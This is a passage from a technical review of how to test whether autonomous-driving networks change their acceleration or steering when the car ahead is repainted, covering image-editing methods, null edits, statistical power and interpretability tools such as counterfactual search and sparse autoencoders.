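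A much newer model has a similar weakness. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which produces written reasoning along with a path. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways motion. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle ahead, 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into it. The model's visual features encoded the obstacle, since a simple decoder could detect it from them almost without error, but this information had too little effect on the planned speed.

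These results make any repainting test harder to interpret. A model like Alpamayo-1.5 could keep the same acceleration behind a green car because the car ahead has little influence on its speed, which would be no reason to trust it. An effect of paint might be easier to see in its steering. The car ahead has more influence on *SEFAR*'s network, whose only input is the image.

Researchers have named several of these failures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which a model works out the previous action from past observations and repeats it. In the inertia problem, a model that knows its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Some researchers dispute the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that rejected causal confusion as the explanation and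 attributed the failures to the unfamiliar situations that a model's own mistakes lead it into. The paper treats the problem as unsolved under either explanation, because each case has needed its own fix and no fix has been shown to work on another case.

### Could the network be confusing green cars with green lights?

*SEFAR*'s network broke the rule far more often for green cars than for blue ones. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the network partly confuses a green car with a green traffic light.

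The idea is plausible because the same network is supposed to accelerate at a green light when the road ahead is clear. If the training data contain many such moments, green in the image is correlated with accelerating. The network should respond only to a small, bright green spot on a traffic signal, but responding to any green is simpler and would work nearly as well if few other things in the simulated town are green. A standard ResNet34 also averages its final features over the whole image before computing an output, which removes much of the information about where the green was.

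The green truck is evidence against this explanation, because it has more green paint than a green car but caused fewer failures. The network may respond to something more specific than the amount of green, or the explanation may be wrong.

If this explanation is right, painting the car ahead red should lower the driving model's acceleration. A test would have to record the acceleration itself, because the change would not show up in a count of broken rules.

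A more direct test could borrow a method from Gagvani and colleagues. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a planner's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. When they edited a green traffic light to red, a small set of features changed sharply. For *SEFAR*'s network, the test would have three steps:

1. Edit traffic lights from red to green and record which features become more active.
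2. Repaint the lead vehicle from white to green in scenes with no traffic lights, and check whether the same features respond.
3. Hold those features at the values they had for the white car and run the network again. If the extra acceleration disappears, it came through the traffic-light features.

Researchers should repeat the third step with randomly chosen features, since interfering with any part of a network may change its output. The method is also fairly imprecise. When Gagvani and colleagues turned up individual features by hand, the planner's braking changed in the expected direction only 61 per cent of the time, and a feature's response to an edit correlated weakly (0.17) with its effect on braking.

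Retraining would give a clearer answer. Researchers could change the "go" light in CARLA from green to magenta, record new driving data and train the same network again. If confusion with traffic lights caused the original result, magenta cars should now make the network accelerate and green cars should not.

### Or is green simply unfamiliar?

The network may instead have learned nothing about green at all, because its training data contained almost no green cars.

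Suppose each paint colour in the worked example has its own input, which is 1 when the car ahead has that colour and 0 otherwise. If no green car appears in training, the green input is always 0, so it never affects the error and training never adjusts its weight. The weight keeps its random starting value. The first green car on the road then moves the output up or down by that amount, although the model has learned no link between green and any action.

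*SEFAR*'s failure rate for green is compatible with this. The network's output on every seed image was zero or below. If many of those outputs were only just below zero, random changes in both directions would raise nearly half of them above zero. The 39.7 per cent failure rate therefore doesn't show that green paint consistently raises the acceleration. The rate for blue could be lower just because blue cars were more common in the training data.

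The three explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Green cars went with speeding up in training | Confusion with green lights | Green cars were unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car green and test several retrained networks | Acceleration rises each time | Acceleration rises each time | Direction varies between networks |
| Paint the car another colour that is rare in training, such as pink | Little effect | Little effect | Effect of similar size |
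| Retrain with magenta "go" lights | Green cars still have the effect | Magenta cars have it instead | Green cars still have an effect |

In the first test, the retrained copies should start from different parameters. If they all start from the same ImageNet parameters, they may all react to green in the same way without having learned it from driving. The explanations can also be true together. A network trained on only five green cars, all speeding up, has learned to link green with speeding up from very little data, and green cars are still unusual inputs for it.

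Adding many green cars that speed up and slow down equally often to the training data should reduce the effect whether the network had learned a false link or had seen too few green cars. This could help fix the problem, but it would not show which explanation is correct.

The easiest check is to examine the training data, which does not require a new network. A simulator can record the colour, distance and speed of every vehicle, so researchers could count the green lead vehicles and compare the recorded acceleration behind them with the acceleration behind other cars at the same distance and speed. If there are many green cars and the accelerations match, neither a link between green cars and acceleration in the data nor unfamiliarity with green cars is a likely explanation, and confusion with traffic lights becomes the leading one.

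## How can a test show that colour alone caused the change?

To show that colour changed a driving model's output, a tester runs the model on two images of the same scene that differ only in the colour of the vehicle ahead. The tester chooses the scenes, edits the vehicle's colour, checks the edit, runs the model on both images, and compares the outputs. A mistake at any step can produce a difference that looks like an effect of colour.

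### Choosing scenes and holding the rest fixed

Every scene must meet the precondition of the rule under test, such as a vehicle within ten metres in the same lane. Scenes should also come from many places and include cars of many original colours, because a hundred near-identical scenes mostly repeat one result.

A scene the model already handles badly makes a poor seed image, because it is hard to tell how much of the error the edit caused. Woodlief and colleagues therefore ran the highest-ranked of their five segmentation networks on all 3,475 original photographs and dropped the 42 on which it scored below 95 per cent. They acknowledge that this may have removed scenes in which an edit would have made a poor result worse.

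If a model also takes speed, route or past motion as input, the tester has to keep these the same in both runs. If it takes several frames, the car has to be green in all of them. Some networks also keep a memory of earlier images. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023), which compares a network's outputs on original and altered camera images while a vehicle is driving, notes that such a network needs its internal state saved and restored around each comparison. Otherwise, the second output would depend partly on the first image.

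### Four ways to repaint a car

The cleanest method is to render the same scene twice in a simulator, changing only the vehicle's colour. CARLA stores a scene as objects with positions, so a tester can pause the traffic, repaint one vehicle and take a second picture with everything in the same place. The simulator recalculates the reflections. This would suit the network that Mozumder and colleagues tested, because all its driving data came from CARLA. A model trained on real roads might not react to real paint as it does to simulated paint.

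Shifting the hue of a car in a real photograph leaves every pixel outside the car's outline unchanged, but the car itself can look wrong.

A diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind the *SEFAR* results, takes a photograph and a written instruction and generates a new version of the photograph. It can repaint a car convincingly in shade or sunlight, but it may also redraw anything else in the picture. When Gagvani and colleagues had an image-editing tool add a stop sign to a street, it put the sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Mozumder and colleagues tried to prevent unwanted changes by having ChatGPT write two prompts for each edit, one describing the change and one listing changes to avoid. A tester can also limit the damage by copying only the repainted vehicle from the new image into the original.

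Editing a video is harder, because a diffusion model that edits each frame separately may produce a slightly different car each time. *AutoMT* avoids this by editing one image and having a second network generate the video that follows. In a colour test, though, the generated traffic could differ from the recording in many ways besides the colour, so the tester would have to generate the white car's video in the same way.

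The fourth method, neural reconstruction, uses recorded video to build a three-dimensional model of the scene, which software can then show from new camera positions. In 2022, Woodlief and colleagues judged the available methods too limited for their tests because these could move an object by only a few metres or degrees, and could remove one only if another frame showed what was behind it. Repainting a car requires neither moving nor removing it. However, a simple reconstruction records each surface as it looked when filmed, including shade and reflections, so the tester has to separate the paint from the light falling on it. The method does let the camera move through a real street, which closed-loop testing requires.

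### The hue-shift recipe

Woodlief and colleagues give the most explicit recipe for repainting a car in a photograph:

1. Choose a photograph in which people have labelled every pixel, and select the pixels of one car.
2. Convert those pixels to hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and lightness (from black to white).
3. Calculate the car's average lightness. If it is above 100, on a scale that presumably runs to 255, treat the car as white. Lower the lightness of every pixel above 100 by a random amount between 20 and 50. Then raise the saturation of pixels that have a lightness above 100 and a saturation below 50.
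4. Shift the hue of the whole car and convert the pixels back.

White cars need the third step because white paint has almost no saturation, so a change of hue alone would be invisible. The windows usually look the same after the change because they are dark, and hue barely shows in dark pixels.

For the same reason, the recipe should have little effect on a black car, so some of the 50,000 recoloured images may show a car in nearly its original colour. These images would make the networks look less sensitive to colour than they are.

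Recolouring the car this way also changes its lamps. Woodlief and colleagues print an example in which a red car and its brake lights both become blue, and they note that blue brake lights would probably break regulations on real cars. This may matter little to a network that only has to label the car's pixels, but a driving model is supposed to respond to brake lights. If the edit turned lit brake lights blue, a model that had correctly learned to slow down for red ones might speed up, and the test would wrongly record this as a reaction to paint. Leaving the lamps out of the edit would solve the problem, but someone would have to mark them first, because the photographs' labels treat each car as a single object.

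Strong glare causes a different fault, in which the shifted reflections break up into blocky patches that no real car would show. The method's advantage is speed, as recolouring one image took about a tenth of a second, less than a fifth of the time needed to add a car or a person.

### Why swapping the whole vehicle does not test colour

Simulators make it easy to replace a white hatchback with a different vehicle that is green, but this changes more than the colour. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, swap vehicle models in CARLA to turn near misses into collisions. In their opening example, the replacement car is faster than the original, and the car under test hits it. Replacements can also be longer, so their software checks that each one fits into its gap in the traffic. This method works for finding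 crashes, but if the new vehicle is also a different colour, a tester can't tell whether colour contributed to the crash.

A vehicle's size can affect the model's reaction even in a single image. A truck 2.5 metres wide at a distance of eight metres takes up as much of the picture's width as a 1.8-metre-wide car at less than six metres. A model that judges distance by apparent width would treat the truck as closer than a car at the same distance and might brake harder, whatever the truck's colour. To test colour, the tester needs the same vehicle model, in the same place and moving in the same way, with different paint.

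### Checking the edit

Automatic image editors fail often enough that someone must check their output. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to repaint vehicles in surveillance photographs. The instructions were to recolour the whole body, keep the colours realistic and leave the vehicle's front or rear visible. Only 6,028 of the 14,040 resulting images, or 43 per cent, passed quality control.

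*AutoMT* automatically checks that each edited scene keeps the same type of road, that the parts of the test fit together logically, and that the requested change is visible. In its own tests, 41 per cent of the edited German scenes and 48 per cent of the Californian ones passed all three checks. Most rejected scenes failed because the requested change did not show up properly. *AutoMT* mainly adds objects or changes the weather, which is harder than repainting a car.

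None of the three checks tests for unwanted changes. Licensed drivers who rated pairs of scenes that had passed noticed that trees had disappeared from one scene. *AutoMT* considers the test still valid because the trees were not critical. That is reasonable when testing whether a car slows down for an added pedestrian. It would be a problem in a test of paint colour, where the output should not change at all and a missing tree might cause a small change.

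The higher figure of 91.3 per cent for the driving images in *SEFAR* comes from a narrower check. Mozumder and colleagues used classifiers that detect the features in the rule's precondition, such as a vehicle in the same lane, so an image could pass with altered brake lights or a missing tree.

A check for colour edits would compare the car's outline before and after the edit, measure how much changed outside that outline, inspect the lamps, and confirm that the car has the new colour. Woodlief and colleagues tried to judge realism automatically by training a classifier on more than 48,000 original and edited images. The classifier learned to distinguish original images from edited ones, but could not tell realistic edits from unrealistic ones. They then inspected by hand only the images that had caused inconsistencies.

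Inspecting only the failures takes less work, but it makes the failure rate hard to interpret. If the tester removes spoiled images from the failures but leaves them among the passes, the rate will be too low. The person checking the images should therefore see a random sample of all the edits, without knowing how the model responded to each.

### How much change to allow

The comparison step needs a metamorphic relation, the rule for how the output may change between the two images. *AutoMT* writes its relations in three parts: *given* a type of road, *when* the scene changes in a certain way, *then* the car should slow down, turn, or keep its current speed and steering. It has no operation for repainting a car, but a relation for paint fits the same form. Given a vehicle within ten metres in the same lane, when the tester repaints it, then the model should keep its acceleration and steering.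 With a for acceleration, s for steering and D(x, f) for the repainted image, the relation is

|a(x) − a(D(x, f))| ≤ ε₁ and |s(x) − s(D(x, f))| ≤ ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are separate tolerances for the two outputs.

*AutoMT* runs six driving networks on each scene and uses the variance of their predictions to set the range in which speed and steering must stay. The range therefore depends on which networks are in the group. Adding an erratic seventh network could widen it and make the test easier for the other six to pass.

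Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving*, use fixed limits instead. When the weather or certain properties of other road users change, the steering angle must not change by more than one degree. They took their limits from earlier studies and adjusted them after a pilot experiment. Their method also allows a tolerance set as a percentage of the original output. A percentage tolerance would not work for acceleration, because if the model's acceleration behind the white hatchback were zero, the tolerance would also be zero, and any change behind the green one would count as a violation. A fixed limit in metres per second squared avoids this.

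Ayerdi and colleagues base their limit on the network's behaviour in normal conditions. They measure how far its outputs on original and altered training images depart from the relation, then set the limit in proportion to the largest departure. The limit therefore adapts to each network, but one odd frame can determine it, and a network that is erratic in normal driving gets a looser test.

In a test of colour, null edits, which leave the vehicle's colour unchanged, give a better reference. Suppose 95 per cent of them change the acceleration by less than 0.05 metres per second squared. A change of 0.3 metres per second squared after repainting would then be hard to attribute to the editing. A tolerance set this way is the smallest change the test can reliably detect, which may be much smaller than any change that matters on the road.

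People do not always agree with such limits. In *AutoMT*, 15 drivers judged whether the networks' responses to 118 edited scenes were reasonable, and their judgements matched the automatic verdicts in 66.2 per cent of cases. The software reported a violation that the drivers did not see in 14.8 per cent of cases and missed one that they saw in 19 per cent. Agreement among the drivers was only fair (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the mismatch reflects differences of opinion about driving.

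### Null edits and seeds that can only get worse

How to make a null edit depends on the editing method. With a diffusion editor, the tester asks for a white car to be painted white. With the hue-shift recipe, the tester sets the shift to zero, which still darkens a white car and makes it slightly more vivid. In a simulator, the tester renders the same scene twice. If the model's output changes as much after null edits as after edits that turn the car green, the green colour did not cause the change.

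Mozumder and colleagues report no null edit, so it is unknown how often their network would have broken the rule if the editor had redrawn the vehicle in its original colour. The closest substitute is their set of blue edits, in which the same editor recoloured the same vehicles and the network failed on 11.3 per cent of images. Editing alone should not account for much more than that, unless the editor handles green much worse than blue or blue paint itself makes the network accelerate less. Editing could therefore explain all of the failures for blue, but it would leave most of the 39.7 per cent for green unexplained.

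Every seed in *SEFAR* was a pass, so an edit could never turn a failure into a pass, and even random disturbance looks like harm.

Suppose a network breaks the rule on 100 of 1,000 scenes, and an edit unrelated to colour shifts its outputs slightly up or down. Thirty borderline passes become failures and thirty borderline failures become passes, so the network still fails on 100 scenes. A tester who tested only the 900 scenes that originally passed would see thirty new failures, a rate of 3.3 per cent, and no improvements. A larger shift or more borderline scenes would raise that rate.

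A test can correct for this bias by including scenes on which the model fails and counting the changes in both directions. Alternatively, it can run null edits on the same seeds, since these are subject to the same bias. If null edits led to failures 8 per cent of the time, for example, subtracting that rate would leave about 32 percentage points of the green result but only about 3 points of the blue one.

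### What 1,000 edited images are worth

*SEFAR*'s ten edits of each seed share the same road, distance and lighting, so their results tend to be similar and provide less information than results from ten different streets would.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-seed correlation, ρ. It is 0 if edits of the same seed are no more alike in their results than edits of different seeds, and 1 if all the edits of a seed pass or fail together. With m edits per seed, n images are worth

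n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 1,000 images are worth about 182.

The 95 per cent margin of error on a failure rate p is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of independent images. For p = 0.397, the margin is 3.0 percentage points when n is 1,000 and 7.1 when n is 182.

| Assumed correlation ρ | Equivalent independent images | 95% margin on 39.7% |
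|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.1 | 526 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 182 | ±7.1 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±9.6 points |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, because Mozumder and colleagues do not report how the 397 failures were distributed over the 100 seeds.

More edits of the same seeds would help very little. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred edits of each seed would give only as much information as 198 independent images in total, and no number of edits could raise this above 200. A thousand different seeds with one edit each would give as much as 1,000 independent images, for the same number of images as in the original test. Even separate seeds may not be fully independent, because they came from a generator fine-tuned on frames from one simulated town. The results may therefore apply better to that town than to streets in general.

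If the test includes null edits, the tester doesn't have to assume a correlation. For each seed, the tester subtracts the share of null edits that failed from the share of green edits that failed. This gives 100 differences. If they averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error would be 0.40/√100 = 0.04, and the effect of green would be 30 percentage points, plus or minus about 8. Comparing each scene with itself also removes much of the variation between easy and difficult scenes.

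### Reporting the size of the change

A failure count gives every crossing of the limit equal weight and leaves out any change that doesn't cross it. Suppose repainting the vehicle ahead raises one network's acceleration from −0.01 to 0.01 metres per second squared in 40 per cent of scenes, and another's from −1.5 to −0.1 in every scene. Under the rule against accelerating, the first network fails in 40 per cent of scenes and the second never fails, although repainting removed almost all of the second network's braking.

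The tester should report the size and sign of the change in output for each pair of original and recoloured scenes, as well as the share of pairs that break the rule. If green paint raises acceleration by 0.3 in half the scenes and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the average change is zero even though the model is sensitive to paint. A graph with one point per scene, plotting the output before the edit against the output after it, would show these changes and how many original scenes started just below the limit.

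Other researchers already record the size of an effect. Woodlief and colleagues sort the loss of accuracy after an edit into three bands, divided at 5 and 10 percentage points. Ayerdi and colleagues measure the distance between the expected and actual outputs, and combine the distances from recent frames so that a jump in one frame does not set off an alarm. Combining frames in a similar way would help distinguish a brief reaction to green paint from one that lasts several seconds.

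### What closed-loop runs add

In a closed-loop test of colour, the model controls the vehicle in two simulated drives that start from the same position, one behind a white car and one behind a green car. Comparing the drives shows whether a small extra acceleration builds up or whether the model brakes as the gap shrinks.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues compare pairs of drives in CARLA. They record speed or steering over time and count differences only while the relation being tested applies, which for paint could mean while the vehicle ahead is within ten metres. Because two drives can differ in timing, they first align them with dynamic time warping, which matches similar moments even if one comes slightly later. This prevents false alarms, but it could also hide an effect of paint. If the model brakes half a second later behind a green car, the method may line up the two braking manoeuvres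 and find little difference. The tester should therefore also compare the smallest gap to the car ahead in each drive, without realignment.

Closed-loop tests need their own null comparison because, as Naziri and colleagues allow, a driving system may behave slightly differently each time it runs the same scenario. The tester therefore has to repeat the drive with the white vehicle several times and measure how much those runs differ before attributing any change to green paint.

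Closed-loop tests are harder to run on real footage, because a recording shows only what the camera saw on the path the car took. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) addresses the task of using the full video and motion record of a real drive to predict what the camera would have recorded if the car had braked or accelerated instead. A test of paint colour would need such predictions for both colours, and errors in them could affect the two drives differently.

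Closed-loop testing is slow, which limits how much of it is practical. Yousefizadeh and colleagues needed about two minutes on average to evaluate one scenario, and they limited each search method to 200 simulations. The hue-shift recipe can produce more than a thousand images in two minutes. It therefore makes sense to screen many scenes with open-loop tests and then simulate those with the largest changes. Some of those changes will be large by chance, so before simulating, the tester should repaint the same scenes and keep only the ones in which the model reacts again.

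## How can one find out which property of a car a model relies on?

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. If the map highlights a green hatchback, the model is using that part of the image, but the map would look the same whether the model was using the car's colour, its shape, its width or the shadow beneath it. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has stopped at a traffic light. A map can show that the light influenced the decision, but not that its red colour did.

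Some saliency maps are unreliable even about which parts of the picture matter to the model. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *OCTET* that a saliency map can be independent of the model it is supposed to explain and merely trace the edges in the picture.

### Moving pixels in PilotNet

The PilotNet team built its map from the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each position in the image. Each layer contains many feature maps, which respond to different patterns. The method averages these within each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. Averaging discards which patterns were present, so a response to blue bodywork counts the same as a response to a horizontal edge. PilotNet could have used colour, because its input had two colour channels as well as one for brightness.

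In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues checked whether the highlighted areas control the steering. They split each of 200 images into the highlighted pixels, with a 30-pixel margin around them, and the background. They slid one part sideways, kept the other still, and ran the network on the result. Sliding the highlighted part changed the steering in proportion to the distance, and by nearly as much as sliding the whole image. Sliding the background had a much smaller effect.

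This experiment is better evidence than the map alone, because the team changed the input and measured the output. It showed that the position of things in the highlighted areas largely controls PilotNet's steering. But those areas included lane markings and road edges as well as cars, so the experiment doesn't show how much the cars contributed. It also can't separate a car's properties, because shifting a car 20 pixels to the left moves its colour, shape and shadow together. An equivalent test for colour would leave every pixel in place, shift the hue of the highlighted areas in one set of images and of the background in another, and compare the changes in steering.

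### Comparing several edits

A tester with a list of candidate properties can edit each one and compare how much the model's output changes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, did something similar with six publicly released driving models, using only their planned paths. They took 246 real scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited versions of each, one with the pedestrian erased and one darkened and tinted to resemble night. They measured the average distance between the original path and the new one over 2.5 seconds.

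For every model, the lighting edit moved the path further on average than erasing the pedestrian did. Erasing the pedestrian had the larger effect in only 4 to 23 per cent of scenes. To check the effect of the editing itself, Yang and colleagues pasted patches from the same editing tool onto empty road. These patches had 5 to 17 per cent of the effect of erasing a pedestrian.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so its path often didn't need to change when the pedestrian was removed, while the lighting edit changed every pixel. A driver might also reasonably drive more slowly at night, though Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan.

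A tester could apply the same approach to the green hatchback by separately repainting it, moving it two metres closer, switching off its brake lights and erasing it. If repainting changed the acceleration by 0.3 metres per second squared and moving the car closer changed it by only 0.1, the model would be more sensitive to the change of paint than to two metres of distance. The results would cover only the properties the tester edited.

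### Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision

A counterfactual explanation starts from the output instead. The tester chooses a different decision, such as "go" instead of "stop", and software searches for the smallest realistic change to the image that produces it. The tester then looks at what changed. Jacob and colleagues write the search as minimising

L(M(G(z)), y) + λ d(z, z₀)

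where M is the driving model, y is the chosen decision and G is an image generator that draws a picture from a list of numbers z. The list z₀ reproduces the original photograph. L is small when the model makes the chosen decision, d is small when the picture has changed little, and λ sets the balance between them.

The generator is there to keep the picture realistic. A search that altered pixels directly would usually end with a faint pattern that people can't see. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) points out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Limiting the search to pictures that the generator can draw makes it more likely to find changes that people can recognise, such as a lamp lighting up.

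Three projects have used this approach on driving scenes. They explain classifiers that choose between actions such as moving forward and stopping, so their results do not cover steering angles or acceleration.

*STEEX* keeps the layout of the scene fixed and changes only its appearance. It sorts the pixels into 20 classes, such as car, road and building, and describes the appearance of each class with a separate list of numbers, so the tester can let every class change or only one. Jacob and colleagues found that their classifier relied on the colour of traffic lights and on brake lights, as it should. But when they let only the buildings change, green gleams on the facades switched the decision to "move forward", and red gleams switched it to "stop".

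That classifier therefore responded to red and green even where those colours are irrelevant to driving. This makes it more plausible that *SEFAR*'s network responds to green cars as if they were green lights, although the two networks differ in design, training data and output.

*OCTET* describes a scene as up to 40 "blobs", many of which correspond to single objects. Five numbers give a blob's position, size, proportions and rotation, and a longer list gives its style. The search can therefore be limited to where the car ahead is or how it looks. When both could change, Zemni and colleagues found that the distance to the car ahead affected the decision. When only style could change, they found that the brake lights affected it. In one scene, they were surprised that turning on a different vehicle's brake lights was enough to change the classifier's decision to "stop".

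They also tested whether people can spot a fault from such images. They trained a classifier to judge whether the car could turn right and deliberately gave it a flaw, so that cars on the left side of the road also affected its answer. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 scenes and the classifier's decisions, and half of them also saw counterfactual images. When asked to describe the classifier's behaviour, 65 per cent of those who saw the images mentioned the left side, and none of the others did. This flaw concerned position, and people might find it easier or harder to notice that a model relies on colour.

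*SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023) uses a saliency map to guide the search. It trains an image generator with a penalty for altering pixels outside the highlighted areas, and the generated images produce the chosen decision 93.8 per cent of the time. In one example, the generator fades out the vehicle ahead completely and the decision changes from "stop" to "go". This shows that the vehicle's presence matters, but not whether its colour does, because the whole vehicle was removed. In another, the generator fades a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turns a street sign into a green traffic light, so it is unclear which of these changes was necessary. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to focus on relevant features. That is hard to infer from the location of the changes, because the saliency map directed them there.

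*STEEX* and *OCTET* exposed reliance on the appearance of lamps and facades, but none of the three papers reports a decision that depended on a car's paint. This is only weak evidence that paint had no effect, because the search looks for the smallest sufficient change. If lighting the brake lamps is enough to turn "go" into "stop", the search can end there without trying green paint. To look for an effect of paint, a tester would have to let the search change only the bodywork, not the lamps. The size of the change needed to flip the decision would then be more informative than whether the search succeeded, since *STEEX* flipped more than 99.5 per cent of decisions.

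### How the image generator can mislead the search

A counterfactual image depends on what the generator can draw as well as on what the driving model responds to. Before *OCTET* can search for a counterfactual, it has to redraw the photograph with its own generator. Zemni and colleagues report that redrawing alone changed the classifier's decision for 8.7 per cent of images, and for 27 per cent when they left out a step that keeps the classifier's internal features similar between the photograph and the copy. Without another safeguard, some objects disappeared from the copy, especially grey cars that blend into the road.

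A tester could easily mistake that last fault for an effect of colour. Suppose a generator tends to leave grey cars out of its pictures but keeps yellow ones. A search for the smallest change that switches the classifier from "stop" to "go" might then turn the car ahead grey, and the tester would conclude that the classifier ignores grey cars, even though the generator had removed most of the car from the picture.

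Generators also reproduce combinations of features that are common in their training data. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided image editors rely on such correlations. For example, if most yellow cars in an editor's training data are taxis, it might add a roof sign when the tester asks only for yellow paint. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* similarly criticises existing methods for often changing several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. It proposes editing individual objects or parts separately.

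It is therefore safer to treat a counterfactual image as a suggestion of which property the model may rely on. The tester should compare the image with the redrawn copy instead of the photograph. The tester should then make the same change another way, such as by repainting the car in a simulator, and check whether the output still changes.

### Looking for a named property inside the network

Researchers who can read a model's activations can look for colour there. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method for this called concept activation vectors. To make a vector for "green car", researchers would collect images with and without green cars, record one layer's activations for each image, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They would then calculate whether shifting the activations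 slightly along the vector raises the acceleration the model outputs.

*FastCAV* (2025) used such vectors to test colours in an image classifier and found that red was most important for the classes "ladybug" and "fire engine". Nobody appears to have tested vehicle paint in a driving model this way.

The vectors can also be misleading. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that they can overlap with vectors for other concepts, vary between layers, and depend on where the concept appears in the image. A vector for "green car" might partly represent green traffic lights. It might also partly represent any object in the middle of the picture if all the example cars were straight ahead.

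### Sparse autoencoders on a driving model

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a list of features, without naming a property in advance. The usual reason for rewriting activations this way, given in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, because networks learn more features than they have dimensions.

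The single-camera planner built by Gagvani and colleagues combines the image, route and past motion into a list of 384 numbers just before it proposes paths. Gagvani and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 415,663 of these lists, one for each recorded frame. The autoencoder converts each list into 384 features, at most 24 of them active, and is trained to reconstruct the original list from those features as accurately as possible.

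To match features to things in the image, the researchers made 615 edited scenes, including 193 with a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. They recorded each feature's average change between the original and edited images. They then raised features one at a time by hand, converted the features back into 384 numbers, ran the rest of the planner and measured its braking. If a feature rises when a light turns red, raising it by hand should make the planner brake harder.

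The match was weak. Effects went in the expected direction 61 per cent of the time, compared with about half by chance. The correlation of 0.172 means that a feature's response to an edit accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. The feature with the strongest and most consistent effect on braking belonged to a group that was most active during fast, straight driving. A strong effect on braking therefore does not prove that a feature represents something like a red light.

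An effect of paint could be even harder to find, because one car's paint could account for only part of the 14.3 per cent of feature variation that came from the image alone. The autoencoder also had only as many features as the planner had numbers, whereas *Driving the Wrong Way* describes autoencoders with more, so a minor property such as the colour of the car ahead may not get its own feature.

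### Applying the method to a repainted car

The earlier test for confusion with green traffic lights started from features that respond to those lights. A broader test would look for any features that carry the effect of paint:

1. Train the autoencoder on frames that include many cars of each colour. Without green cars, it may have no feature for green paint.
2. Repaint the lead vehicle from white to green in several hundred scenes, and make a null edit of each. In half of the scenes, find the features that change more after repainting than after the null edit.
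3. In the other half, run the model on the green car but hold those features at their values for the white car. Then do the reverse, running it on the white car with the values for the green one.
4. Repeat step 3 with randomly chosen features that are about equally active.

Suppose green paint raises the acceleration by 0.30 metres per second squared and null edits raise it by 0.02, so 0.28 is due to the paint. If resetting the chosen features reduces the rise from 0.30 to 0.05, while resetting random ones reduces it only to 0.29, the chosen features account for about nine tenths of the paint's effect. The case would be stronger if setting those features to their green-car values while the model sees the white car produced a similar rise. To call them paint features, the tester would also have to show that they respond little when the car moves further away or when a hedge beside the road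 turns green.

Some features may also respond to the paint even though resetting them does not change the acceleration. The network would then represent the colour without using it, much as Alpamayo-1.5 represented obstacles that had too little effect on its planned speed. If the acceleration changes with the paint but no feature responds, the autoencoder has probably missed the relevant activity, and the paired edits would still show that the model is sensitive to paint.

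Resetting a feature often means lowering it. Gagvani and colleagues only raised features in their main tests, so it is unclear how well this step would work on their planner.

### What each method can show and what access it needs

| Method | What a positive result shows | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The model uses a region of the image | Activations or gradients |
| Shifting pixels | The position of things in a region affects the output | Outputs, once the region is known |
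| Paired edits of several properties | Which of the listed properties changes the output most | Outputs |
| Counterfactual search | One set of changes is enough to flip the decision | Gradients |
| Concept activation vector | The output is sensitive to an internal direction linked to a named property | Activations and gradients |
| Sparse autoencoder with adjusted features | Which internal features carry an effect to the output | Activations, and the ability to change them |

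Gradients measure how the output would respond to small changes in the input or activations. Calculating them normally requires the model's parameters, which manufacturers have for their own models but outside testers often lack. A tester who can only run a model on chosen images can still use paired edits, or a search like *SEFAR*'s for attributes that nobody suspected.

The methods also differ in how much time and computation they take. *OCTET* needs 17 days to train its generator on one graphics processor, then about 28 seconds per image. A tester with full access to the model could use a counterfactual search on a few dozen scenes to find candidate properties, then test each candidate with paired edits on many more. A sparse autoencoder is worth the extra work when the tester already knows that paint changes the output and needs to know how, for example to tell whether the model responds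 to green cars as if they were green lights.

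## When is such a dependence a fault, and how serious is it?

A tester may show that a driving model speeds up slightly when the white hatchback ahead becomes green, and that the colour itself caused the model to speed up. To call this a fault, the tester also has to argue that the colour should have made no difference. The seriousness of the fault depends on how far it moves the car, how long it lasts and how often it happens.

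### Three grounds for calling a property irrelevant

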